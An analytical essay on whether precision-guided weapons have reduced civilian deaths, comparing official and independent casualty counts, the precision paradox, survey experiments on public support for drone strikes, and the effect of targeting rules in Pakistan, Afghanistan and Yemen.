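American officials said the Kosovo campaign had involved only 20 to 30 incidents of collateral damage, but Human Rights Watch confirmed 90 in which civilians had died. It inspected 42 of the sites and checked the rest against witness accounts, press reports and official records. Yugoslavia's government claimed at least 1,200 civilian deaths and as many as 5,000, while Human Rights Watch could verify about 500. The government blamed NATO for 95 deaths at Dubrava prison, but NATO's bombs had killed about 19 prisoners there, and Serbian guards and security forces had shot at least 76 afterwards. Outside counts can therefore be lower than official ones, and a government under attack has reasons to exaggerate.

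The widest gap comes from the war against Islamic State. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, two journalists, visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and published their findings in The New York Times Magazine in 2017. They found that one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, which implies an official rate of about one in 155. The areas they visited may not have been typical, so their figure may not hold for the whole war. But the areas would have to be extremely unusual to account for a 31-fold difference.

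The estimates for the battle of Mosul in 2016 and 2017 differ nearly as much. The Pentagon's figures for civilian deaths range from 320 to 1,400, and those of several non-governmental organisations from 10,000 to 11,000. Many of the higher counts attribute all of these deaths to coalition and Iraqi strikes, although Islamic State was also killing civilians, and the public evidence isn't enough to determine how many people each side killed.

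Comparing an independent count from one war with an official count from another can make harm appear to fall when it hasn't. Human Rights Watch's figure for Kosovo works out to about 21 civilian deaths per 1,000 weapons, while the coalition's own rate against Islamic State works out to six or seven strikes per 1,000 that killed a civilian. A reader comparing the two could easily conclude that bombing had become safer. Khan and Gopal's rate for the war against Islamic State is much higher, at 200 of every 1,000 strikes.

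### Averages and rare disasters

In its report on civilian casualties in 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged 153 deaths in Yemen, where the United States had carried out more than 1,000 strikes on the Houthi movement in seven weeks. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) attributes 80 of the deaths to an attack on the port of Ras Isa, 68 to one on a detention centre, and five to one on a house in Sanaa. The first two attacks account for 97 per cent of the total.

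Assuming roughly 1,000 strikes, the official average is about 0.15 deaths per strike. Without those two attacks it would be 0.005, or 30 times lower. Airwars counted at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents, which gives about 0.22 per strike. It had also reported all three of the acknowledged incidents to the US military, so the official count depended partly on outsiders noticing them. "Strike" is also an imprecise unit here, since the attack on the port was a series of strikes.

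In other campaigns, too, a few incidents caused a large share of the civilian deaths. In Kosovo, 12 of the 90 incidents caused nearly two-thirds of the deaths. In 1991 two laser-guided bombs hit their intended target, the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, and killed 408 people. The Pentagon had taken the shelter for a command centre. William Arkin, a military analyst who studied the damage for a Harvard team, told the Monitor that more than a tenth of all civilian deaths in that air war happened there.

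A short record can make a weapon look much safer than it is. Suppose that one strike in 500 kills 100 people and the others kill nobody. The true average is 0.2 deaths per strike, but 300 strikes have a 55 per cent chance of including no disaster. An air force that tested a new system on those 300 strikes could truthfully report that it had killed no one. Evaluators need either a very large number of strikes or a close study of near misses to detect a fall in this kind of harm.

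### Strikes that have to be repeated

Amos Fox, a military researcher at the University of Reading, argues that precision can increase civilian harm even when every bomb hits its target. He calls this the Precision Paradox. It arises only when a strike fails to achieve its purpose and the attacker strikes again, because each further strike endangers more civilians.

His examples begin with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American aircraft tried to kill 13 senior Iraqi leaders in the first weeks. Every attempt failed, and together they killed more than 100 bystanders. After two satellite-guided bombs hit the home of Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali, the Pentagon announced that his rule of terror was over, but he had survived. In Mosul, Islamic State fighters tunnelled between buildings, so when the coalition bombed one house, the survivors moved to another, and the coalition bombed that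 too. The battle lasted more than eight months and destroyed over 40,000 homes. In Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, 14 of 24 neighbourhoods were in ruins by the end. American officials had described the strikes there as part of the most precise bombing campaign in history.

The mechanism is believable, but Fox goes further and says that guided and unguided campaigns cause comparable destruction. He concedes that he has no direct evidence for this, because nobody can fight Mosul again with unguided bombs and most of the useful data is secret. He offers the paradox as a rule of thumb, not a law, and accepts that the claims for precision hold up better in counterterrorism than in conventional war.

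Repeated failure affects unguided bombs too. Suppose that only one hit in five achieves its purpose. An attacker using guided bombs that never miss needs five for each success. In 1991 it took about 30 unguided bombs to get one hit, so an attacker using those would need about 150. A guided bomb would have to kill about 30 times as many people as an unguided one for the two methods to kill the same number of people per success. That could happen if most unguided bombs fell on empty ground, but it is unlikely in a crowded city, where a bomb that misses one house usually hits another.

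Defenders of air power reply by comparing it with older methods. Sewall, a former Pentagon official who also ran a human-rights centre at Harvard, writes that modern US-led air campaigns kill "surprisingly few" civilians by historical standards. That is plainly true compared with the bombing of Hamburg or Tokyo. But in the war against Islamic State, the realistic alternatives included unguided bombs, smaller guided ones, artillery, a slower ground assault, and leaving some targets alone. A RAND study that Fox quotes found that the United States had shifted risk from its soldiers to Raqqa's civilians by relying on local allies and keeping few of its own troops in the city.

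Fox's account of Mosul also shows a weakness in counting deaths per target. Suppose a bomb hits a house and kills a family, but the fighter it was meant for escapes through a tunnel. A second bomb then hits the next house and kills him and another family. An analyst could record two targets hit and one family killed for each, the same rate as if the coalition had bombed two fighters and killed both, along with a family each time.

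## Did precision make force easier to use?

Deaths per bomb and deaths per target don't measure changes in the number of attacks. If guided weapons led governments to attack more often, total harm could have risen even as each strike became safer. Total harm rises whenever the number of attacks grows by a larger factor than harm per attack falls. Many critics of precision warfare believe this happened after the Cold War.

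A government can increase its use of force by starting more wars, staying in them longer, carrying out more strikes within a war, or hitting targets it would once have considered too close to civilians.

### Four kinds of growth

Precision led to more wars if governments started some that they would have avoided with cruder weapons. The available evidence is mostly a count of military campaigns. Conetta (2017) points out that the United States has run air campaigns in a dozen countries since the end of the Cold War, none against a threat to its existence, and concludes that better targeting lowered the threshold for war. But the end of the Cold War also removed the rival most able to retaliate, which would have made intervention easier with any weapon.

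Comparing countries that acquired the weapons at different times would be a better test. By 2016, 15 countries had followed the United States, Israel and Britain in acquiring armed drones, and more than half of them have carried out drone strikes. That could mean owning drones encourages governments to use force, or that the governments most likely to fight are also the most likely to buy drones.

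Precision made wars longer if governments kept fighting when they would have given up with cruder weapons. Public support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as American casualties rose (Walsh and Schulzke, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, 2018). Weapons that keep soldiers out of danger might therefore slow the loss of support. The war in Afghanistan, which lasted almost 20 years, fits this idea, but the Vietnam War also lasted for years with far more American deaths.

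Extra strikes are the easiest kind of growth to count. CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016) gives a total of about 574 US drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia since 2002. Dudziak (2022), in a review of *Humane*, notes that President Obama used armed drones more often in his first year than George W. Bush had in eight. Strikes in Somalia rose again after Maven arrived. Working out what would have happened to the targets without drones is much harder. Some strikes probably replaced commando raids or attacks by jets, and others may have replaced arrests. David Dunn, one of the critics whose arguments Walsh and Schulzke (2015) review in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, writes that drones made it "easier to kill suspected terrorists than to arrest them". A strike in place of an arrest counts as a replaced use, but it can still add to the deaths, because the arrest would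 probably have killed fewer people.

The best evidence that precision led planners to approve strikes closer to civilians would be a list of targets they rejected in one war and approved in a later one because their weapons had improved. Governments rarely publish such lists. NATO used only guided weapons in Belgrade, which suggests that it would have left some targets there alone if it had only had unguided bombs. Conetta similarly doubts that commanders would have attempted many of the mistaken strikes on homes, hospitals and wedding parties without "undue confidence" in precision. On his account, air forces offset the added safety by attacking riskier targets, much as Peltzman thought drivers of safer cars took more risks.

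Bombing near civilians is not new, though, if the baseline is 1945, when Allied aircraft burned whole cities. The Yale law professor Samuel Moyn, in *The Long and the Short of the History of the Laws of War* (2021), dates the legal rule that only combatants may be targeted, and the ban on excessive collateral damage, to the 1970s. Guided weapons may have made some urban targets acceptable again under those stricter rules.

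### The argument from cost

All four kinds of growth could follow from one argument, which has three premises:

1. Precise weapons lower the expected cost of using force.
2. A lower expected cost makes people more willing to use it.
3. Leaders act on that willingness.

Walsh and Schulzke argue that two features of armed drones make force easier to use. One is selectivity, the ability to find and hit a particular target without harming people nearby. The other is the safety of the pilot, who may sit thousands of miles away. With older weapons, pilots usually had to choose between the two, because flying low to aim better made them easier to shoot down. A guided bomb dropped from a crewed jet is selective but still puts the crew at some risk. People may like drones mainly because they protect pilots, so evidence about drones doesn't isolate the effect of precision.

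The link between cost and war comes from a theory in which governments bargain over a dispute and compare each possible settlement with fighting. Suppose two states disagree over something worth 1 to each of them. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost it $c_1$ and its opponent $c_2$. Both states prefer a settlement to war if the first state's share *x* satisfies

$$p - c_1 \le x \le p + c_2$$

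Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.2. Both sides would then prefer any share between 0.4 and 0.8 to fighting. If drones cut the first state's cost to 0.05, the range narrows to 0.55–0.8. A peaceful settlement is still possible, but the two sides have less room to misjudge each other. Walsh and Schulzke infer that drones could create incentives for more and longer conflicts.

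They also observe that accurate weapons impose higher costs on the other side, which works against that conclusion. If the opponent's cost rises from 0.2 to 0.35, the range runs from 0.55 to 0.95 and is as wide as it was before drones. The weaker state can expect worse terms, but war need not be more likely. The argument holds only if drones lower the attacker's cost by more than they raise the opponent's.

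Other critics focus on domestic politics. The scholars John Kaag and Sarah Kreps call drones a "moral hazard" because they shield American citizens, politicians and soldiers from the risks of killing. They worry that a president who can fight without American deaths may no longer need the public's permission. Zach Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu accept that drones lower the threshold for war but think this could be good, because governments might be more willing to stop massacres abroad and a drone operator who is in no danger can hold fire when civilians are near.

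### Experiments on public support

Most of these arguments rested on theory or on past wars, so in early 2015 Walsh and Schulzke tested the second premise in an experiment. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans through an online labour market and randomly assigned each to read one of 12 invented news stories about a planned US attack in Yemen. The stories varied the means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and the goal (striking terrorists, protecting oil shipments, stopping mass killings or saving a government from overthrow). About 300 people read each story.

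Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They supported drone attacks more than ground attacks whatever the goal, and more than attacks by piloted aircraft except when the goal was to stop mass killings. But the differences were small. Average support in every group fell between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve", and using drones instead of ground troops affected support about as much as the reader's sex did. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip opinion in a closely divided country but would not make an unpopular war popular.

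The stories also differed in what they told readers about risk. The drone story said that no American personnel would be in danger, the aircraft story said that the enemy was not thought to have weapons that could hit planes, and the ground story did not mention danger. When a later replication gave all the groups the same information about risk, the difference in support between drones and ground troops disappeared. This result fits the second premise, because readers seem to have responded to the lower risk. It also suggests that any other method that protected American soldiers equally well would be just as popular.

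Evidence from Europe fits the premise less well. Researchers surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany in 2022 and published the results in 2025. Some participants read about a plan to attack terrorist bases with paratroopers, others about a plan to use drones, and a third group read the drone story with a reminder that none of their country's soldiers would be at risk. On a seven-point scale, average support was 3.77 for paratroopers, 4.00 for drones and 4.06 for drones with the reminder. The reminder made people think military deaths less likely (3.46 with it and 3.99 without, also on a seven-point scale) but hardly changed their support. Most of the difference between drones and paratroopers came from Poland, and in Germany it was not statistically significant.

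Two more groups read the drone story and the reminder, plus a warning. One group was warned that drone strikes had often killed civilians, and the other that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists. The warnings lowered support by 0.27 and 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers varied), respectively. Replacing paratroopers with drones and adding the reminder had raised it by only 0.14.

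Earlier American research had also found that civilian deaths matter a great deal to the public. Wakeman's *Public Opinion on the Use of Force* (2012) describes an experiment in which Walsh asked 1,248 people about strikes on training camps in Yemen. In the standard story, a drone strike would probably succeed and kill no civilians or Americans. Each of the other versions changed one detail, so that the strike would probably fail, kill civilians, or be a raid with about 25 American casualties. Civilian deaths appeared to reduce support the most.

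In Walsh (2013), *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, published in a journal in 2015, people who had read about precision weapons were less tolerant of civilian deaths than people who had read about other weapons, although the described outcomes were identical. Walsh argues that precise weapons raise expectations, so people judge the same deaths more harshly. In experiments by Roblin, described in Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon*, support for force was lower when civilian deaths were foreseeable than when they were accidental, and lowest when they were intentional. This suggests another possible reason for Walsh's result, since people may find it harder to believe that a very accurate weapon killed someone by accident.

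Precision can therefore raise support for force by reducing the harm people expect, and lower it by making civilian deaths less excusable. The second effect depends on the public hearing about those deaths. In Somalia, the official count of civilian deaths was far below independent counts, so most Americans would have had little reason to object.

The public also seems reluctant to approve strikes near civilians. In November 2015 CNAS surveyed 2,148 American adults. Among respondents told that civilians were near the target, 25 per cent preferred piloted aircraft and 16 per cent preferred drones. Respondents in this group were also twice as likely to oppose any strike as those told that no civilians were nearby. Those told that the objective mattered little to national security tended to oppose strikes by either kind of aircraft. That counts against the fear that drones make trivial targets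 seem worth attacking, at least to the public.

### From opinion to decisions

The third premise is about governments, and opinion surveys can't test it. Voters don't approve individual strikes, and a small change in support may not worry a president who is determined to fight. Walsh and Schulzke make this point about their own results. Governments may also carry out drone strikes in secret, and the public can't approve or oppose strikes it doesn't know about.

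The experiments also ask people about a single attack that a news story has just explained to them. Real voters know much less. In the CNAS survey, 54 per cent could not identify the Predator as an armed drone, and half believed drones operated under different rules of engagement from piloted aircraft. Approving one strike in a survey is different from supporting a war in its tenth year. Kaag and Kreps fear that people will stop paying attention, and a question about support may not detect that, because someone who never thinks about a war can still answer it.

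Surveys could understate or overstate the effect on governments. The researcher Charles Hyde calls the American public's aversion to casualties a myth, but he found strong evidence that politicians and senior officers believe in it. If they do, a weapon that avoids American deaths could make leaders much bolder even if it hardly changed voters' views. Better evidence would come from records of meetings in which officials discussed an attack and said whether they would have ordered it without drones. Comparing how often presidents used force before and after drones became available would also help, but other things changed at the same time, including the threat from terrorism.

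### Would the wars have happened anyway?

Conetta and Moyn rely on history instead. Conetta sees the weapons as the main cause. He notes that although each target now takes far fewer weapons, the United States had dropped more than 70,000 bombs on Afghanistan and 150,000 on Iraq and Syria by 2020. He also argues that guided weapons helped bring down the Afghan and Iraqi governments so quickly that chaos followed. He puts the death toll at 160,000 in Afghanistan and 300,000 in Iraq and thinks people should judge precision warfare by those figures.

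Moyn emphasises law and public image. In *How the U.S. Created a World of Endless War* (The Guardian, 2021), he argues that Obama greatly expanded the war on terror while making it "sustainable for a domestic audience", partly by making it look humane. On this view, Americans who might have demanded an end to a brutal war accepted one fought with drones and supervised by lawyers. Moyn doesn't recommend brutality, and he points out that brutal wars can last a long time too. He wants the public to debate whether to fight at all, as well as how.

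Critics reply that these wars had other causes. The United States invaded Afghanistan because of the September 11 attacks. It invaded Iraq despite enormous protests and with a large ground force, so the prospect of a war without American casualties can't explain that decision. The lack of a draft also explains the public's patience afterwards more simply than humane conduct does, because many Americans knew nobody who was fighting. About 2.7 million Americans served in the Vietnam War, many of them draftees, and 58,000 died. Some 775,000 served in Afghanistan over the first 18 years, and about 7,000 died in Afghanistan and Iraq combined.

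Conetta could answer that better weapons are one reason so few Americans had to serve and die, and this seems at least partly right. Dudziak doubts that law did as much as Moyn thinks. She compares modern war with the slaughter of animals, which people stopped noticing once it moved from neighbourhood butchers to distant plants. She thinks the distance of America's wars and the way Americans remember them affect the public more than the rules do. In Just Security's *Oh, the Humanity*, the legal historian John Fabian Witt says Moyn gives too little weight to drones and guided missiles, which made the new standards of conduct possible. That criticism weakens Moyn's claim about law but could strengthen Conetta's claim about weapons.

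Governments also fought long wars with crude weapons. Britain bombed rebels in northern Iraq and Waziristan in the 1920s, and the United States bombed insurgents in Vietnam, mostly with unguided bombs. Walsh and Schulzke report that later assessments found these attacks had little effect on the insurgents or made them stronger. *Not Humane, Just Invisible*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, argues that war and policing were hard to distinguish long before Obama's drones. *How Humane Wars are Inhumane*, in The National Interest, adds that, on Moyn's own account of American conduct after Vietnam, there was no period of peace for the United States to abandon.

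These examples show that governments can bomb weaker opponents for years without precise weapons, but not that they would have bombed as many places or as often. For any war that would not have happened without precise weapons, the baseline is peace, or whatever violence would have continued without American involvement, rather than a war fought with cruder weapons.

American action against al-Qaeda offers a rough comparison. After the group attacked two US embassies in 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at targets in Sudan and Afghanistan but did not keep up the attacks. After 2002 it carried out hundreds of drone strikes on militants in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Cruise missiles were already guided and put no pilots at risk, so precision and safety alone were not enough to produce a long campaign. Two other changes probably mattered: the September 11 attacks had made Americans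 far more willing to use force, and drones, unlike missiles, could watch a target for hours before striking. There is therefore a fairly strong case that new weapons added to the use of force in these smaller campaigns, which involved few American ground troops, but a weak case that they did so in the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq.

### Drones and escalation

Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun suggest that drones make major wars less likely and small ones more likely, because a government can carry out a limited strike without sending soldiers into a fight that might spread. Another scholar, Boyle, thinks rival powers could drift into conflict by using drones for reconnaissance flights and small attacks that they would not have risked with piloted aircraft.

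The survey evidence is mostly about the initial decision to use force. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reports a CNAS survey in which almost 70 per cent of respondents were willing to send drones into contested territory, and drones had more support than piloted aircraft. In CNAS's 2015 survey, respondents preferred drones to piloted aircraft whether the risk of retaliation was high or low, and the level of risk made no significant difference to their support for a strike. These results suggest that people find it easier to send a drone than a pilot into a dangerous situation. They don't show what people would want to do if the other side shot the drone down. Backing off might then be easier because there would be no dead pilot to avenge.

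Fear of a strong opponent still seems to restrain people. When CNAS asked about real adversaries, people were most opposed to air strikes on China, with either kind of aircraft. The preference for drones was strongest for strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. Most earlier American drone strikes had targeted militants who could do little to hit back, so they provide almost no evidence of how a government would respond to drone strikes on its own territory.

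## Did rules or weapons set the level of harm?

Newer weapons usually arrive alongside new rules, so comparing one war with another can't show which of the two changed the death toll. Cases where a government changed its rules but kept much the same weapons are more useful. The United States tightened its rules for drone strikes in Pakistan around 2011, and in Afghanistan it tightened them in 2009 and loosened them in 2017.

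### What limits a strike

The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians. It also limits attacks on military targets when civilians are nearby, mainly through two duties. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military, and to choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the expected military advantage.

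Precaution and proportionality have different baselines. Precaution compares a planned attack with other ways of achieving the same result. It doesn't require an attacker to accept a lower chance of success, according to *Targeting in an Urban Environment* (2024), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy. An officer may therefore lawfully reject a smaller bomb that might not destroy the target. Proportionality in effect compares the attack with calling it off. Both duties depend on what the attacker could have known beforehand, so a high death toll doesn't by itself prove that a strike was unlawful. Writers with military experience argue in Just Security that precaution protects civilians more in practice, because proportionality weighs lives against military gains, which can't be measured on one scale.

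Armed forces also issue rules of engagement, orders about when troops may use force that are usually stricter than the law. These may prohibit attacks on certain targets, with certain weapons or at certain times of day. Commanders also keep a list of places that troops must not attack, such as hospitals and schools, and a list of military targets that troops may attack only under certain conditions.

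Before a planned strike, American forces estimate how many civilians it might kill or injure. Just Security describes the method, which works roughly like this:

1. Planners take the radius within which the weapon's blast and fragments could do damage, and check it for civilians and protected buildings.
2. If they find any, they look for ways to reduce the danger. They might switch to a guided bomb, delay the explosion until the bomb is inside the building, attack from another direction, or aim at a part of the building further from the neighbours.
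3. If civilians are still at risk, the method produces a number, based on population density, the strength of the buildings, the time of day and the results of earlier strikes. Recent surveillance of the site overrides the standard figures.
4. That number helps determine whether the strike can go ahead and who may approve it. An estimate of two deaths, for example, might send the decision from the targeting team to a one-star general.

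American doctrine used to call the limit in the last step the noncombatant casualty cutoff value. It has dropped the term, but the level of approval required still depends on the expected number of deaths. A government can change the limit, or the certainty it demands, without buying new bombs.

### Near certainty in Pakistan

In May 2013, President Obama announced that the United States would carry out drone strikes outside declared war zones only with "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. The earlier standard, reasonable certainty, had allowed for some civilian deaths. The raw counts make the new rule look very effective. Bennett-Jones, reporting for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, gives 371 strikes in Pakistan before the speech, which killed between 416 and 953 civilians, and 42 after it, which killed between zero and six.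 Civilian deaths per strike fell from between 1.1 and 2.6 to at most 0.14.

To test whether the rule caused the fall, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, applied a method called regression discontinuity to the Bureau's data. Researchers normally use it where a fixed threshold decides who gets something. If a scholarship goes to everyone who scores 60 in an exam, students with 59 and 61 are nearly alike, so a sharp difference in their later earnings probably comes from the scholarship. In the Pakistan study, the calendar takes the place of the exam score. In simplified form, the model is

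$$y_m=\alpha+\beta\,C_m+f(t_m)+\varepsilon_m$$

where $y_m$ is the number of civilians killed in month *m*, $C_m$ is 0 before the rule took effect and 1 afterwards, $f(t_m)$ is the trend over time, and $\varepsilon_m$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The researchers fit one line to the months before the change and another to the months after it. The gap between the two lines at the date of the change is β, which they attribute to the rule.

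They put that date at July 2011, almost two years before the speech. Officials who had carried out the policy told them that the stricter approvals began well before the announcement, and a statistical search for a break in the data pointed to the same summer. At that date the model shows about 12 fewer civilian deaths a month, or two fewer per strike. The averages on either side also differ greatly:

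| Pakistan, monthly averages | Before July 2011 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The per-strike figures are total deaths divided by total strikes. Monthly deaths would have dropped to about seven if only the number of strikes had fallen, and to about three if only the deaths per strike had fallen. The drop in deaths per strike therefore mattered more than the drop in the number of strikes, although both helped.

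This design can account for gradual improvement. War on the Rocks' *Precise and Popular* (2022) reports that residents of Pakistan's tribal areas said targeting got better between 2009 and 2011, and attributes the change to newer Reaper drones and more analysts and linguists. Slow changes like these should show up in the slope of the lines, so that the jump measures only sudden changes.

The size of the jump is uncertain, though. The estimates of 12 deaths a month and two per strike use fairly short periods around July 2011. With four years on either side, they shrink to about nine a month and one per strike, and none of these results is significant at the usual 5 per cent level on the study's most cautious test. Raman and colleagues also found no clear jump when they looked at individual strikes instead of monthly totals. The estimate may also be too large because they used the data to help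 choose the date, and a search for the sharpest break tends to pick a moment when chance has exaggerated it.

The result may also reflect an attack earlier in 2011, when two missiles hit a meeting of tribal elders at Datta Khel and killed more than 40 people. Such a deadly month just before the break raises the end of the first trend line, and the months after an unusually bad one tend to be better whatever anyone does. The attack also led to an internal review that gave the State Department more say over strikes, gave Pakistani leaders advance notice of some of them, and paused CIA attacks while Pakistani officials were visiting the United States. Even if the break is real, the study can't separate the effect of the near-certainty standard from the effects of these other rules.

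The study also has no comparison group. Raman and colleagues would have preferred to compare Pakistan with Afghanistan but lacked the data. They acknowledge that the most dangerous militants may already have been dead by 2011, leaving fewer targets worth a hasty strike. But they found no jump at the same date in the number of strikes or of militants killed.

They also estimate that the policy saved 320 civilians. This uses a status quo baseline, which assumes that without the policy, later strikes would have killed as many people as earlier ones under Obama, about 2.8 each. According to War on the Rocks, civilian deaths had been falling every year from 2009, so a baseline that continued this trend would probably give a smaller number.

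The death counts are also uncertain, because civilian deaths from air strikes can be hard to recognise, according to CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. But even the lowest estimates for the months before July 2011 average 7.7 deaths, and the highest for the months afterwards average 2.8. Miscounting could explain the whole fall only if reporting had become much worse.

### Looser and tighter rules in Afghanistan

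In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. Emergency strikes on such places had caused most of the civilian deaths from the air. The *Combined Forces Air Component Commander 2008-2013 Airpower Statistics* from AFCENT, the US air command for the region, show that aircraft released 1,439 weapons in the first half of 2010, 31 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2009. In the second half, after McChrystal had left, they released 3,661, 77 per cent more than a year earlier.

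His order and departure may not fully explain the fall and rise, because the United States was also sending more troops, and more fighting on the ground means more calls for help from the air. The figures also count weapons, not deaths, so they can't show whether the strikes that still went ahead became safer.

Along with his limits, McChrystal introduced an award for "courageous restraint", which soon failed. Raman and colleagues cite research that the effort saved civilians but led to more American casualties. Lushenko, who worked on the Pakistan study, has written that in reducing civilian deaths from counterterrorism drone strikes "no such trade-off exists". That may be true of Pakistan, where there were few American soldiers on the ground to protect, but it is much harder to believe of a platoon under fire.

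In 2017, President Trump lifted the near-certainty requirement for parts of Somalia, and the US military relaxed its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan. Crawford (2020), in *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020*, found that the number of civilians killed by US-led air strikes in Afghanistan rose by 330 per cent between 2016 and 2019. The US military called the report "one-sided", according to AFP.

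Crawford's summary also compares 2017–2019 with the previous ten years, and on that baseline the increase is 95 per cent. The earlier figure is much larger, presumably because 2016 was a quiet year by the standards of the war. A critic of the new rules would naturally quote the larger figure, and a defender the smaller one.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the rules. The United States was escalating its attacks on the Taliban while reducing its troops on the ground, so some air strikes may have replaced ground operations that would also have killed civilians. The 330 per cent figure is a rise in total harm, so if aircraft released more than 4.3 times as many weapons in 2019 as in 2016, each weapon killed fewer civilians on average. Even then, the new rules could still be to blame, because looser rules let crews attack targets they would previously have had to leave alone.

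### Two presidents in Yemen

The American strikes on Yemen's Houthi movement offer a more recent comparison. *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), by the Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights, counts 213 civilians killed between December 2023 and May 2025. Of these, 208 died during Trump's second term (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), although his campaign lasted less than eight weeks and President Biden's lasted 13 months. Official figures also rose, from two civilian deaths acknowledged by the Pentagon across all its operations in 2024 to 153 in 2025 (Singh and Ali, 2026).

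The rules had changed in the meantime. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and widened the categories of permitted targets. The administration also ended a programme begun in 2022 that called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised keeping the programme.

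The two campaigns differed in intensity as well as in rules, and nearly all the deaths acknowledged for 2025 came from the attacks on the port of Ras Isa and a detention centre. With so few incidents, the difference in harm could be due to just two decisions. Approval levels and target categories are meant to control such decisions, so the looser rules are a plausible cause. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* says that American forces routinely protect civilians more than the law requires. That could be true under both presidents, since rules can become much looser and still be stricter than the law.

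### Did precision allow strict rules or more strikes?

These cases suggest that the same weapons can kill very different numbers of civilians under different rules. People draw opposite lessons from this about precision.

Supporters can argue that precise weapons made strict rules possible. A bomber crew in 1944 could not be nearly certain of sparing the house next door, so a near-certainty rule would have banned almost all bombing near homes. Drones let Obama demand that standard and still carry out strikes. On this view, the rules determine how close a government gets to the lowest death toll its weapons allow.

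Critics can say that precision weapons let governments strike where they once held back. This could happen without anyone loosening a rule. Suppose officers may approve any strike with a pre-strike estimate of two deaths or fewer. Of 100 possible targets in a town, 20 pass the test with unguided bombs and 70 with guided ones. Guidance makes the original 20 strikes safer, but the 50 new ones are in riskier places, so suppose the average stays at 0.5 deaths per strike. Total deaths rise from 10 to 35. To keep them at 10, the army would have to tighten its limit until the average fell to about 0.14.

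Real rules can work this way. Just Security notes that a restricted target list may require precision-guided weapons for targets in populated areas. An air force without such weapons would have to leave those targets alone. According to Raman and colleagues, Obama authorised strikes outside declared war zones at ten times Bush's rate, and later said that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy".

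Both readings fit Pakistan, because they use different baselines. Compared with the same campaign under the old standard, the stricter rules probably saved many lives. Compared with no drone campaign, even the roughly 90 civilian deaths after July 2011 were added harm, unless the strikes prevented deaths elsewhere. Many local people seem to have used a third baseline. About two-thirds of the 116 residents interviewed for the War on the Rocks article supported the strikes, partly because they thought drones had succeeded where local militias and the Pakistani army had failed. The sample was small, and people who had fled or lost relatives might have answered differently, but these residents had a realistic view of the alternatives.

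### Accurate weapons aimed at civilian targets

All of this assumes that the attacker wants to avoid harming civilians. *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, by Bales and Mutschler, gives the example of a Russian cruise missile that destroys a power substation in the Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv. The apartment blocks nearby are still standing, but the people in them have no heat, light or water. A count of deaths from the explosion would make the strike look very clean.

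Bales and Mutschler argue that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used accurate weapons to destroy civilian sites in Yemen. The two countries launched more than 25,000 air raids there between 2015 and 2022, and over a third hit civilian sites such as farms, markets and water plants. Investigators could not identify 39 per cent of the targets, so civilian sites made up more than half of those they could identify. Destroying so many small sites with unguided bombs would have wasted aircraft and munitions, but guided bombs made it practical. When an attacker aims to destroy civilian sites, better accuracy increases the harm each strike does.

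They conclude that restraint comes from political systems rather than precise weapons. Voters, courts and a free press can make civilian deaths politically damaging for a democratic government, and in earlier experiments people were less tolerant of such deaths when the weapons were precise. Their best evidence is that Saudi and Emirati aircraft kept more closely to military targets when they fought Islamic State in Syria under American targeting rules. But the enemy there was also different, and the two governments may have had less reason to punish the civilians around it.

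Israel is a difficult case for the theory, as Bales and Mutschler acknowledge. It has elections and courts, yet its war in Gaza has killed enormous numbers of civilians. They reply that checks on its government have weakened and that this may help explain the toll. That is possible, but a theory that counts a democracy as eroding whenever it shows little restraint would be hard to disprove. They would need to show that the erosion came first and that stronger democracies behaved differently in comparable wars.

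### The bombs dropped on Gaza

The argument over Israel's bombs was at first about whether they were guided. In December 2023, an American intelligence assessment found that 40 to 45 per cent of the air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided. President Biden spoke that week of "indiscriminate bombing". In *Amid outcry over civilian casualties in Gaza*, Seyler (2023) reported that American officials responded by saying pilots can drop unguided bombs accurately by diving towards the target or flying lower, with computers to predict where the bomb will land. A Pentagon official said Israel was using such tactics.

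Steve Ganyard, a former Marine Corps pilot, told Seyler that a 55 to 60 per cent share of guided weapons would be the highest in the history of urban warfare. This seems wrong, because NATO used only guided weapons in Belgrade. The officials gave no figures for how often the Israeli bombs hit their aim points, so their claim shows what pilots can do with unguided bombs, not how accurate these strikes were.

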